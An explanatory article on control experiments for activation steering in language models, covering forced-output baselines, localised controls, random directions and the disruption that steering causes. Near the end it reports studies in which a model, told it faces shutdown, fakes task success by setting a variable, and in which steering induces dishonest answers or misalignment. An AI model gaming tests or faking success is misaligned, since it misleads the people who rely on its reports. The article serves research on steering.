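# Controls for activation-steering experiments: forced-output baselines, localised control interventions, and why they matter

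## What steering experiments claim and what else could explain their results

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, usually by adding a vector to them during a run. The model's weights stay the same. Engineers use steering to make models more truthful or less toxic. Researchers also use it as an experiment. They add a vector that they take to stand for anger or honesty, for example, and watch the behaviour change. They then conclude that the model has such an internal state and that the state produces the behaviour. That conclusion can be wrong even when every measurement behind it is right. Control experiments are meant to detect this error.

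### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A reply therefore takes many runs, and from the second onward the input includes the model's own earlier output.

Most of the models that researchers steer have several dozen layers between input and output. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes how these layers work together. Each token starts out as a long vector (1,600 numbers in the older model GPT-2-XL). Every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. This running sum is the residual stream. Inside a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network then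 works on each token separately.

After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final vector with that token's stored output vector. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, a vector that an experimenter adds at layer 10 remains part of the total at the end unless a later layer cancels it. The vector can therefore shift the logits even if no later layer uses it.

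The KV cache stores the results that each layer computed for earlier tokens, so that the software doesn't have to compute them again. The model's attention heads use these results when it produces a new token. If an experimenter steers the first twenty tokens of a reply and then stops, both the words already written and the cached results computed under steering can affect token twenty-one.

### Adding a direction and taking one out

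Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, built each of their vectors from one pair of contrasting prompts. They ran the model on "Love", recorded the residual stream at a chosen layer, did the same for "Hate", and subtracted. The difference is the steering vector v. They then ran the model on some other text and added the vector at that layer, multiplied by a strength c:

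h′ = h + cv

Here h is the residual stream before the intervention, and h′ is the stream that the remaining layers receive. This intervention is called activation addition. With the love-minus-hate vector added, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of completions that talked about weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

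A single pair of prompts is a noisy source, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same two-option question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, one letter matching the target behaviour and the other its opposite. With a(p, x) for the activation at the answer letter x after question p, the vector is

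v = average over all questions p of [a(p, matching letter) − a(p, opposite letter)]

The steering vector was added at every token position after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.45. But adding the sycophancy vector slightly reduced the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it was meant to increase it.

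Steering vectors can be built in several ways. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists vectors built from prompts alone, from prompts with answers, and from answers alone, with the activation taken at the last token or averaged over the whole text. So "the anger vector" always means the vector that one procedure produced from one set of texts.

Ablation works the other way round. Instead of pushing the stream along v, the experimenter removes whatever part of it already lies along v. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, give the projection formula:

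h′ = h − ((h·v) / ‖v‖²) v

Adding v shifts the residual stream by the same amount whatever the model was doing. Ablating v changes nothing if the stream had no component along v, so ablation tests whether the model was relying on that direction. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), ablating a sentiment direction reduced a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying the sentiment of sentences by 76%. Ablating it only at the commas reduced that accuracy by 36%, which suggests that the model had collected the sentiment of a clause at its punctuation.

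### The inference, and where it is weak

The usual argument from such results is that steering toward X changed behaviour Y, so the internal state X causes Y. Zou and colleagues say that reading a concept out of the activations shows only a correlation, and that manipulation experiments are meant to establish causal relationships. Turner and colleagues write that steering vectors establish causality, "at least in the limited set of contexts examined".

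The experimenter decided when to add the vector, so the addition caused the change. But the step from "adding v caused Y" to "X causes Y" needs more support. The vector's label comes from the texts used to derive it, and adding the vector may not put the model into the same state as those texts do.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested whether successful steering recreates the model's natural state. The experiments used vectors that restore a task, such as English-to-Spanish translation, when the worked examples in the prompt have scrambled answers. If the vector recreates the natural state, then copying in the activation from a run with correct examples should work too. Copying it only at the steered layer produced less than 2% of the effect of copying the activations at that layer and all later ones. The steering vector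 produced 54% of that effect in a Qwen model and 82% in a Llama model, but it was 77 and 26 times as long as the natural difference between the two runs. When it was shrunk to natural size, the effect vanished. Steering at a layer can therefore succeed without reproducing the state the model naturally reaches there. The experiments don't show how common this is, because they covered one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

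### Four rival explanations

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher adds an anger vector and asks the model whether a bland email is hostile. The model answers "No" without steering and "Yes" with it. The researcher concludes that an internal state of anger makes the model see hostility in others, but four other explanations fit the same data.

1. Generic disruption, meaning a change that many unrelated interventions of similar strength would also cause. The vector has so scrambled the computation that "Yes" and "No" come out nearly at random.
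2. A direct push on the answer tokens. The vector happens to raise the logit of "Yes", and the steered model would also say that Paris is in Brazil.
3. The model's own words. Before answering, the steered model wrote "What a rude message", and an unsteered model with that sentence in its reply would have answered "Yes" as well.
4. An effect that any site or many directions would give. An impatience vector produces the same "Yes", or the anger vector does so at a layer where nobody thinks anger resides.

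All four have counterparts in real experiments. Panickssery's group kept their multipliers small because larger ones degraded the text. Disruption can also be mistaken for a real effect. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a study of risk-taking, Gemma 3 4B had to return a wager and a risk rating as whole numbers. Steering could break the format of the reply, and a program that extracts numbers from broken replies may still return numbers that look like changed bets.

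Adding a steering vector v to the residual stream at strength c can directly change a token's logit. If w is the output vector of the token "Yes", the addition contributes c(w·v) to that token's logit, before the model's final rescaling and any effects of later layers. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors that switch a model from one software tool to another with the output direction of the target tool's first token, at equal strength. The steering vector did better in a band of layers further from the output, so its effect there went beyond promoting that token. Near the output, the token direction did better. Vectors built from multiple-choice answers carry a related risk. Panickssery and colleagues measured activations at the answer letter and report that they always separate by whether the letter was A or B. Unless the answers that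 match the target behaviour are split evenly between the two letters, the vector will include some preference for a letter.

A model's own earlier words could explain its later output. The same paper demonstrates this without steering. The experimenters supplied Llama 2 7B Chat with an answer, A or B, and let it continue. It typically went on to justify the answer, even when that meant agreeing with a user it would normally have disagreed with. Similarly, when a steered model opens its reply with an unusual sentence, the vector may have produced that sentence and ordinary text prediction may have produced the rest. This explanation doesn't apply when the experimenter measures the probability of a single answer letter straight after the question, since the model has written nothing yet, but it matters for essays, step-by-step reasoning and conversations.

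Shih and colleagues found that steering in Qwen was insensitive to the vector's direction. Three comparison vectors of the same length, including one built for another task, worked at least as well as the vector built for the task. In Llama, only the vector built for the task worked. Steering is also often partly insensitive to site. The wedding vector had an effect even at the first layer of GPT-2-XL, and the Llama 2 vectors built at layer 13 also steered from other layers, including some earlier ones where the effect was stronger, until it fell away around layer 17. A good result at layer 13 is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is localised there.

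### What the papers of 2023 compared

The early papers mostly compared steering with other ways of getting the same behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues compared it with system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and fine-tuning. For corrigibility, a suitable system prompt alone raised the score from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the steering vector raised it to 0.93. They also checked that the model kept its general knowledge, but they did not report results for random vectors. Such comparisons help an engineer decide whether steering is worth using, but they provide little evidence about why it works.

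Two of the papers did test random directions. Li and colleagues measured how often LLaMA-7B gave true and informative answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. It did so 30.5% of the time without steering, 31.2% with a random direction and 42.3% with their truthful direction. However, they tuned the strength separately for each direction, and the random one barely changed the model's next-token probabilities, with a KL divergence of 0.02 against 0.27 for the truthful one. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the model would have scored with a random direction that changed those probabilities as much as the truthful one did.

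Turner and colleagues matched the length of the vector instead. A random vector as long as their anger-minus-calm vector had little visible effect on GPT-2-XL's text, though it shifted the output probabilities more than the anger-minus-calm vector did. The dose of an intervention can mean either the length of the vector or the change in the model's output, and two vectors that match on one measure can differ widely on the other.

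Another possible explanation is that steering only has the same effect as adding a word to the prompt. In a test on GPT-2-XL, putting "weddings" in front of the text improved predictions of wedding-related sentences about as much as the steering vector did. On unrelated sentences, the word raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 13%, while the vector barely changed it.

### Two controls under many names

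A forced-output baseline controls for the model's own words. The experimenter fixes the text or token that the model emits, often by prefilling (placing chosen text at the start of the model's reply and letting it continue), and compares runs with and without steering. If an unsteered model given the steered model's words behaves the same way as the steered model, the words are enough to explain the behaviour.

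A localised control intervention tests whether an effect depends on where the experimenter intervenes. The experimenter applies the same kind of intervention at the same dose to another layer, token position or component, or confines it to one part of the run. If the effect persists after the move, it isn't specific to the original site. Neither this control nor a forced-output baseline rules out the other explanations. A matched random direction (a randomly drawn vector at the same dose) helps test whether the effect comes from generic disruption and whether the choice of direction matters. A control question, whose answer steering should not affect, can reveal whether steering is pushing the model towards a particular answer token.

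Few papers use these exact names. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) studies a Llama model that sometimes breaks off and starts again when steered off topic. Its "prefilling control" gives an unsteered model an off-topic opening to see whether it also restarts, and its "matched-prefix experiment" gives the steered model an on-topic opening to continue. Shih's group used what amounts to a fixed-text design, though they didn't call it that. In a separate task, they changed the hidden state behind one written token, left the token itself unchanged, and examined what the model computed next.

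*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes a form of position-restricted steering called "Prefix Steering", which starts at the final token of the prompt and stops after a set number of positions. "Prefix" here means the part of the run that receives the vector, whereas McKenzie's group uses the word for text that the experimenter supplies.

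## What each control holds fixed

A control compares two runs that differ in only one factor. Steering can change several factors at once, so some notation helps show which comparison isolates each one.

### Splitting an effect between words and activations

Suppose a model writes a few sentences and then answers a yes-or-no question. Let a be 1 when the experimenter steers the run and 0 otherwise, and let t be the text in the reply before the answer. Y(a, t) is the probability that the model answers "Yes". T(a) is the text the model itself writes under setting a. An ordinary steering experiment compares Y(1, T(1)) with Y(0, T(0)), so both the activations and the text change.

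A forced-output baseline adds the run Y(0, T(1)), in which the unsteered model continues from the text that the steered model wrote. Adding and subtracting that quantity gives

Y(1, T(1)) − Y(0, T(0)) = [Y(1, T(1)) − Y(0, T(1))] + [Y(0, T(1)) − Y(0, T(0))]

The first bracket is the hidden-state channel. Both of its runs contain the same words, so only the altered activations can make them differ. The second bracket is the text channel, where neither run is steered and only the words differ. The equation holds for any numbers, but interpreting the brackets requires assumptions.

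The experimenter could just as well have forced the unsteered text onto the steered model, which splits the same total differently:

Y(1, T(1)) − Y(0, T(0)) = [Y(1, T(0)) − Y(0, T(0))] + [Y(1, T(1)) − Y(1, T(0))]

Here the first bracket is again a hidden-state channel, measured this time with T(0) in place. Subtracting this estimate from the earlier one leaves

Y(1, T(1)) − Y(0, T(1)) − Y(1, T(0)) + Y(0, T(0))

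This gap is zero if steering adds the same amount whichever text is in the model's context. If it isn't zero, the steering and the text interact. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same expression, called mediated interaction, for medical exposures that act partly through an intermediate variable (a mediator).

One of the two estimates can be zero while the other is large. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) describes a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. One patient takes aspirin only when he is given the drug, and the drug helps him only when he has taken aspirin. The drug therefore doesn't help him if his aspirin is held at its untreated level, which is none, but it does if his aspirin is held at its treated level. A steering vector could likewise have no effect after a bland opening and a large one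 after "What a rude message". An experimenter who forced only one of the two texts would miss this difference.

### From patients to language models

Robins and Greenland (1992) studied this problem in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, which considers how to separate an exposure's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. They showed that randomising the exposure isn't enough, even in a trial that gives each person both treatments in turn. Such a trial yields the equivalents of Y(1, T(1)) and Y(0, T(0)), but a mixed case such as Y(1, T(0)) never occurs by itself.

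They also showed that the usual method, adjusting statistically for the intermediate variable, can give a biased answer. The steering equivalent would be to compare steered and unsteered replies that happen to contain the same sentence. But unsteered replies containing "What a rude message" would mostly be responses to emails that really were rude, so the comparison would mix up the effect of steering with the effect of the email. Forcing the text avoids this, provided the experimenter replays each text on the prompt that produced it.

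Pearl defined the indirect effect in a way that doesn't require linear equations. It is the change in outcome when patients go untreated but each takes the aspirin he would have taken under treatment. He proved that the total effect equals this indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from treated to untreated. This corresponds to the first steering decomposition above. The direct and indirect effects can both be measured from the untreated baseline and added to give the total only if treatment and aspirin don't interact, as in the linear models he discusses.

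Measuring these quantities in people would require testing the same patients twice, and Pearl notes that this is rarely feasible. With a language model, the experimenter can routinely do it by recording the text from one run, restoring the prompt and replaying the text under the other setting. When the software picks tokens at random, T(1) is one draw from many possible texts, so the experimenter averages over a sample of them.

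The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) relies on composition, the assumption that setting the mediator to the value it would have taken anyway leaves the outcome unchanged. This assumption needs a separate check in steering experiments. A steered model should answer "Yes" equally often whether it wrote T(1) itself or received it as forced text. If it doesn't, the forcing procedure itself has an effect, which could happen if the experimenter pasted the text into the user's message instead of the model's reply.

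*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied Pearl's definitions inside language models to measure how much of a gender edit's effect on a model's gender bias passes through a particular component. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) extended the method to long replies in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*. They gave a model the prompt "Talk in prose. What is time?" and replaced one attention head's output with its output under "Talk in verse". They scored the head by how much this raised the probability of a recorded verse reply relative to a recorded prose reply. Steering the highest-scoring heads worked better than steering random heads.

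Sankaranarayanan's group also uses fixed text, but treats the attention head as the mediator and the text as the outcome. In a forced-output baseline, the text is the mediator, and the outcome is the answer that follows it. A high score for a head therefore doesn't measure how much a later answer depended on the words already written.

### A worked example

These numbers are invented, and they use the earlier example of the anger vector and the bland email. The model writes a short comment on the email and then says whether the email is hostile.

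| Intervention | Text before the answer | Answers "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Its own | 20% |
| Anger vector | Its own | 60% |
| None | The text from the steered run | 45% |
| Matched random direction | The text from the steered run | 55% |
| Anger vector at a control site | The text from the steered run | 48% |

Steering raised the rate by 40 percentage points, from 20% to 60%. An unsteered model that reads the steered text goes from 20% to 45%, so the text channel accounts for 25 points, leaving 15 for the hidden-state channel. The 25 points are still an effect of steering, since the vector produced the text. But they don't require a state of anger that persists until the answer, because they also appear in a model without the vector.

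The last two rows concern the remaining 15 points. A random direction at the same dose raises the rate from 45% to 55%, so the anger vector adds 5 points beyond that. The anger vector at the control site raises the rate from 45% to 48%, so 12 points depend on the original site. The text must stay the same in both comparisons, because otherwise the model would write a different comment under each intervention.

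Subtracting both figures (15 − 10 − 3 = 2) does not reliably give the number of points specific to anger at that site, because the 3 points at the control site may be disruption already counted with the random direction. Even the single subtraction, 15 − 10 = 5, is valid only if the anger vector disrupts the model as much as the random one does and its specific effect adds to that disruption. Vectors of equal length can shift the output by different amounts, as they did for Turner and colleagues. If the anger vector in this example causes only 4 points of disruption, 11 points are specific to it. Testing one random direction also doesn't show how much results vary between random directions. If twenty of them gave results between 47% and 63%, the 60% from the anger vector would be unremarkable.

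The table lacks the second estimate of the hidden-state channel, which requires a run with the vector on and the unsteered text in place. If that run gives 35%, the vector adds 15 points with either text and the two estimates agree. If it gives 22%, the vector adds only 2 points with the unsteered text. The other 13 points appear only when the vector and the steered text are both present, so assigning them to either channel would be arbitrary.

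Whether effects "add" also depends on the scale. With the steered text in place, the vector raises the odds of "Yes" from 45:55 to 60:40, a factor of 1.83. Applying the same factor to the unsteered 20% gives 31%, while adding the same 15 percentage points gives 35%. If the missing run gave 31%, there would therefore be no interaction in odds but a 4-point interaction in percentages. Neither scale is correct in general, so researchers who claim an interaction have to state which scale they used.

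### Control questions and the second subtraction

None of these runs excludes a push on the token "Yes". For that, the experimenter asks a control question such as "Is Paris in Brazil?" under the same steering and subtracts its change from the change on the target question:

effect on the judgement = [Y_target(1) − Y_target(0)] − [Y_control(1) − Y_control(0)]

This is the difference-in-differences formula. Economists and epidemiologists typically use it with measurements from before and after a treatment, subtracting the change in an untreated group from the change in a treated one. *On negative outcome control of unobserved confounding as a generalization of difference-in-differences* (Sofer, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) showed that the formula is a case of a broader method, which uses a negative control outcome. The treatment cannot affect this outcome, but the outcome shares the hidden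 sources of error, so an apparent effect on it reveals an error.

*Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) proposed using negative controls to detect confounding and other bias in observational studies. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers urged people to vote in 1998 and measured their turnout in 1999. The researchers also compared the groups' turnout in 1996, which nothing done in 1998 could have changed. A difference would have meant the groups were unequal from the start. They found no substantial difference.

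The analogy with steering is imperfect. In epidemiology, the negative control mainly guards against confounding, where a hidden factor influences both who receives the treatment and how they fare. Steering experiments don't have this problem, because the experimenter decides which runs receive the vector. If steering raises "Yes" on the Paris question, that is a real side effect of the vector. The subtraction still works if the side effect is equally large on both questions. This condition corresponds to additive equi-confounding, which Sofer and colleagues define as the assumption that the bias is equal on the two outcomes. They warn that the assumption may be credible only when both outcomes are on the same scale.

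The same push on a logit changes a probability by different amounts depending on where the probability starts. In the worked example, with the steered text in place, the vector raised the probability of "Yes" on the hostility question from 45% to 60%. If a pure push on the "Yes" token caused that whole rise, it would multiply the odds of "Yes" by 1.83 on every question. On the Paris question, if the model answers "Yes" 2% of the time, the same push would raise this to only 3.6%. Under the formula, 13.4 of the 15 points would then count as a changed judgement, when the correct figure is zero.

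In *Negative controls*, Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) make the general point that a small bias on the control can accompany a substantial bias on the main outcome. Experimenters can reduce this problem by choosing control questions that the unsteered model answers "Yes" about as often as the target question, perhaps "Did the sender write this on a Tuesday?" They can also subtract changes in log-odds, because a pure push on one token shifts the log-odds equally on all questions. Sofer's group offers a more general solution, which matches results by their positions within their distributions instead of by their raw values.

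Penning de Vries and Groenwold also argue that negative controls can lack both sensitivity and specificity. Two side effects may cancel on the control question, for example a push towards "Yes" and a general shift towards refusing to answer. A change on the control question may also come from something that doesn't affect the target. The guidance paper *Negative controls and how to use them* therefore recommends that researchers state the source and expected direction of the bias beforehand. For the anger vector, they would write down, before running either question, that a token push should make "Yes" more likely on both.

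### Why a null result needs a positive control

Several steering controls support a claim by showing no effect, as when a random direction changes nothing or the answer to the Paris question stays the same. But an experiment that couldn't have detected an effect would also show none. If an experimenter removes the anger direction from the activations and the answers stay the same, the model may not use that direction. Or the code may have changed the wrong layer, or the unsteered model may give "No" such a high probability that no intervention at this dose could change the answer.

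A positive control is a condition in which an effect should appear. Hunter and colleagues give the example of a laboratory screen for compounds that stop bacteria from forming a protective film. Some wells receive an antibiotic known to prevent the film completely, which shows that prevention is possible in this set-up. Other wells receive nothing, to show that the film grows without treatment. If either control fails, the researchers can't trust the results for the new compounds.

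The 48% at the control site in the worked example needs the same check. It suggests that the original site matters, unless no vector of that dose could change the answer at the control site. The experimenter can test this by adding a different vector there, one already known to work at that site, and confirming that it has its intended effect. When a forced text makes no difference, the experimenter can force an unmistakable sentence such as "This email is plainly hostile" and see whether the answer changes to match.

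Positive controls can also show how large an effect must be for the experiment to detect it. *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies*, a comparison of statistical methods for medical records, used 160 negative control outcomes and made three synthetic positive controls from each, with planted effects of 1.5, 2 and 4. A steering experiment could similarly add a known amount to the "Yes" logit and check whether the effect shows up on the control questions.

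Hunter and colleagues also describe a control that sets an upper limit on the expected effect. One study tested whether a violent video game makes people complete word stems such as "KI__" aggressively. Critics proposed asking other participants to give as many aggressive words as possible. It would be suspicious if the game produced more aggressive words than this instruction did. Likewise, if a steering vector produces more "hostile" answers than a direct instruction to treat every email as hostile, it becomes more likely that the vector is disrupting the model or directly pushing it toward the answer token.

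### Which control excludes which explanation

The table shows which of the four rival explanations each control excludes or weakens. "Excludes" means that the control rules out the rival, provided that the result favours the researcher's claim and a positive control shows that it could have come out otherwise. "Weakens" means that such a result counts against the rival without ruling it out.

| Control | Generic disruption | Push on the answer token | The model's own words | Any site or direction would do | Claim lost without the control |
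|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-output baseline | No | No | Excludes | No | Steering affects the answer beyond the words it made the model write |
| Matched random directions | Excludes, at that dose | No | No | Weakens, for direction | This vector does more than a typical push of the same dose |
| Vector for another concept | Weakens | Weakens | No | Excludes, for the concepts tried | The effect is particular to anger |
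| Same vector at a control site | Weakens | Weakens, if the site is another layer | No | Excludes, for the sites tried | The effect depends on this layer, position or component |
| Control question | Weakens | Excludes, if its baseline is similar | No | No | Steering changed the judgement and not just the readiness to say "Yes" |

Random directions don't test whether a steering vector directly promotes a token, because they almost never align with that token's output vector. In a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.025, positive or negative, with the output vector of "Yes". The anger vector could have a much larger cosine and, for that reason alone, have a larger effect than every random direction.

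Moving the vector to another layer helps measure how much it directly pushes the model towards "Yes", because its direct contribution to the "Yes" logit is roughly the same from any layer. If the control site in the worked example is another layer at the same token position, the direct push probably accounts for only about 3 of the 15 points. Moving the vector to an earlier token position can't measure this push, because there the vector directly affects the prediction of a different token.

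Only the control in the first row excludes the model's own words as the source of its answer. An experimenter who tests twenty random directions, five layers and a hundred control questions, but lets the model write freely each time, still doesn't know whether the activations or the words produced the answer. The first control is unnecessary only when the model answers immediately after the question.

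All five controls test what adding the vector does, but not whether its label is correct. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models*, examine vectors built from pairs such as "I love talking about weddings" and "I hate talking about weddings". Although only one word differs within the pair, they argue that the shared words can still bias the vector, because the model already associates weddings with happiness. Subtracting one prompt's activation from the other's removes whatever the shared words contribute equally to both, so the objection applies only where "weddings" changes the two activations by different amounts. Averaging over pairs on many subjects should reduce that bias.

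Even if the label is correct, the model may not normally use the direction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the extreme case, a set of activations that has the same value for every possible input. Copying those activations from one run to another could never change the output, so they can't explain why the model treats two emails differently. But adding a vector to them might still change the model's behaviour a great deal. An experimenter who steered there could pass every test in the table and find a way to control the model without finding how it normally reaches its answers.

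## How steering disrupts output in general

A large enough steering vector will ruin a model's output, whatever concept the vector represents. The damage can be hard to recognise, because it may raise or lower the score for the behaviour under study, or leave the text fluent but with more mistakes. A dose sweep, which repeats the experiment at several strengths, reveals this damage only if the experimenter also measures something the vector should not affect.

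### A rising score from a failing model

In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) built a fear vector for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, by subtracting the model's average activation on neutral photographs from its average on frightening ones. Zhou then added the vector at increasing strengths while the model labelled 280 other photographs, 70 each of neutral, happy, sad and frightening scenes.

| Dose | Share labelled "fear" | Balanced accuracy |
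|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4% | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 12.9% | at least 51.9% |
| 1 | 17.9% | 33.9% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 36.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the share of correct labels, averaged over the four emotions. Guessing gives 25%.

A vector that made the model answer "fear" to everything would score 100% on the measure in the middle column, so the column's textbook dose-response curve is not enough on its own to show that steering worked. At dose 1 the model got 66% of the labels wrong, and wrong "fear" labels can account for at most 17.9 points of that. So at least 48% of the photographs received a wrong label other than "fear", up from at most 39% without steering. A vector that only pushed answers towards "fear" could not have caused that increase. The sadness vector failed more plainly. At every positive dose the model called nearly all the photographs sad, and its accuracy was about that of guessing.

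Zhou therefore kept a dose only if balanced accuracy stayed at or above 51.9%, which was 85% of the unsteered level, and the target emotion made up no more than 80% of the answers. The fear vector met both conditions at +0.5 and −0.5, the happiness vector at +0.5, and the sadness vector at no dose. At dose 2, the fear vector failed only the accuracy condition, because fear made up 60.4% of the answers, which was under the cap.

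Removing something can disrupt a model too. Zhou switched off 256 neurons that responded selectively to frightening scenes, and the share of such scenes that the model recognised fell by 12.9 percentage points. The average for the other three emotions barely moved. To find out whether switching off any 256 neurons would do this, Zhou drew 20 control sets of each of four kinds:

- random neurons from the same range of layers;
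- random neurons with the same number in each layer;
- neurons in the same layers with similar average activity, so that the intervention removed about as much signal;
- neurons picked by rerunning the whole selection procedure with shuffled emotion labels, in case the procedure finds important neurons whatever it is looking for.

None of the 80 sets matched the 12.9-point drop, which is good evidence about the neurons but doesn't rule out that the vector disrupts output in general. In a later task, where the model judged earthquake damage, adding the vector had a large effect even though switching off the neurons had little.

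That later task shows a way to measure bias and damage separately. The model saw 65 buildings, 37 of them unsafe. Let H be the share of unsafe buildings that it flagged as unsafe, F the share of the others that it flagged, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Signal detection theory then defines

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ measures how well the model distinguishes the two groups, and c measures how much evidence it requires before it outputs "unsafe". Disruption should lower d′, whereas a stronger tendency to output "unsafe" lowers c.

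The fear vector raised H from 27% to 76%. It lowered c by 1.52 and d′ by 0.49, so the model flagged more buildings without getting better at recognising the unsafe ones. A random vector of the same length lowered d′ by 0.60 but c by only 0.45. The loss of discrimination therefore looks like a generic effect of steering, but most of the shift in c does not. These figures are rough, because the random vector's drop in d′ comes largely from two wrongly flagged buildings, compared with none for the unsteered model.

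### Coherence along the dose curve

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including pirate talk and sycophancy, and had GPT-4.1 grade the replies from 0 to 100. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering, against about 88 when a prompt asked for the behaviour instead. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These are averages over all trials, so scores may be higher at a well-chosen steering strength.

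As the dose increased, trait scores peaked at a low or moderate dose and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. An experimenter who picks the dose with the highest trait score therefore gets text that is already less coherent and relevant.

Damage could also look like some of these traits. Steering raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points over prompting, which Bas and Novak read as a sign that the model has a distinct, easily amplified representation of hallucination. They may be right, but a model that can no longer follow the question also makes things up, and the trait score doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

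Strong steering can hide a behaviour by making most replies incoherent. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the share of coherent replies from Qwen3.5-27B fell to 20% at strength 3 and to 1% at strength 5. The score for misaligned behaviour was low under weak steering because the behaviour had not appeared, and low under strong steering because almost no replies were coherent enough to show it. A score that rises and then falls as strength increases can therefore reflect lost coherence rather than a reversal of the concept's effect.

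Coherent text can still be wrong. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) compared coherence with accuracy in steered Llama models of two sizes. The least coherent replies were right 30–35% of the time, and the most coherent 70–90%. Across individual replies the correlation was only about 0.30, so coherence accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in accuracy. A coherence filter removes the worst output but still passes many replies with damaged reasoning.

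The choice of ability test also matters. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) uses as its main check GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems that the model must work through in writing. It includes the multiple-choice exam MMLU only as a "dose-blind" contrast.

### More changed answers, no better answers

Some steering experiments try to make a model answer correctly, and in these a single accuracy figure can hide disruption. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model (3 million parameters) on an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target, backing out of dead ends along the way. A simple classifier could predict fairly well from the model's activations whether the final answer would be right. They asked whether steering along such a "correctness" direction would produce more right answers.

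Steering did not clearly improve accuracy when Nwadike and colleagues compared steered and unsteered answers to the same 256 puzzles. They built steering directions in three ways. In one of the best cases, a vector built from average differences corrected five answers and spoiled four. A vector optimised to make correct answers more likely corrected five and spoiled three. The classifier's own direction, applied at all 22 attention heads, corrected three and spoiled seven. Even this last result is weak evidence of a real effect, since a fair coin would split ten changes at least as unevenly about a third of the time.

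Steering at more points in each solution changed more answers, mostly for the worse. It also changed the length of the solutions, how often the model backtracked and whether a program could read its final expression. The vectors therefore had an effect, but it looked more like disruption than guidance. The net change in accuracy would have hidden this, because five answers became correct and four became wrong, a net difference of one in 256.

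### The two-sign test

If a vector represents a concept that promotes a behaviour, adding it should increase the behaviour and subtracting it should reduce it. But steering in either direction can disrupt the model, so when adding and subtracting the vector both increase the behaviour, disruption is a possible explanation.

The clearest example comes from *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a single-author LessWrong post from 2026 that the site's automated filter rejected. The author tested the standard Gemma-2-2B-it, which had not been trained to cheat. In the prompt, the author told the model that it was on the last of eight attempts at a coding task, that failure meant shutdown, and that it could fake success by setting one variable. The author then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many separate features, to pick a feature associated with cheating. Holding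 that feature at zero and holding it high each raised the cheating rate by about 25 percentage points. The author concluded that both interventions had disturbed the model's deliberation.

The exact rates are uncertain because two AI judges agreed only moderately on which replies counted as cheating. By the author's rule of thumb, only gaps above 15 points are robust to the choice of judge.

The post also reports that a calm-and-confident vector had different effects in two versions of the scenario. In the version with the fakeable variable, the model cheated 26% of the time unsteered, 44% with the vector added and 4% with it subtracted. When cheating meant copying from a file of stored solutions, the rates were 46% unsteered, 8% with the vector added and 0% with it subtracted. Someone who tested only the second version, and only added the vector, might have reported that calm confidence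 prevents cheating.

Let E(+) be the change from the unsteered rate when the experimenter adds the vector, and E(−) the change when the experimenter subtracts it. The part of the effect that reverses with the vector's sign is [E(+) − E(−)]/2, and the part that stays the same is [E(+) + E(−)]/2.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. It used the difference between the two copies' activations as a "dishonesty" direction, which it added to or subtracted from the honest copy's activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of wrong answers rose from 53% to 80% with the vector added and to 78% with it subtracted.

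| Experiment | E(+) | E(−) | Reverses with sign | Doesn't reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm-and-confident vector, fakeable variable | +18 | −22 | 20 | −2 |
| Calm-and-confident vector, stored solutions | −38 | −46 | 4 | −42 |
| Feature associated with cheating | +25 | +25 | 0 | +25 |
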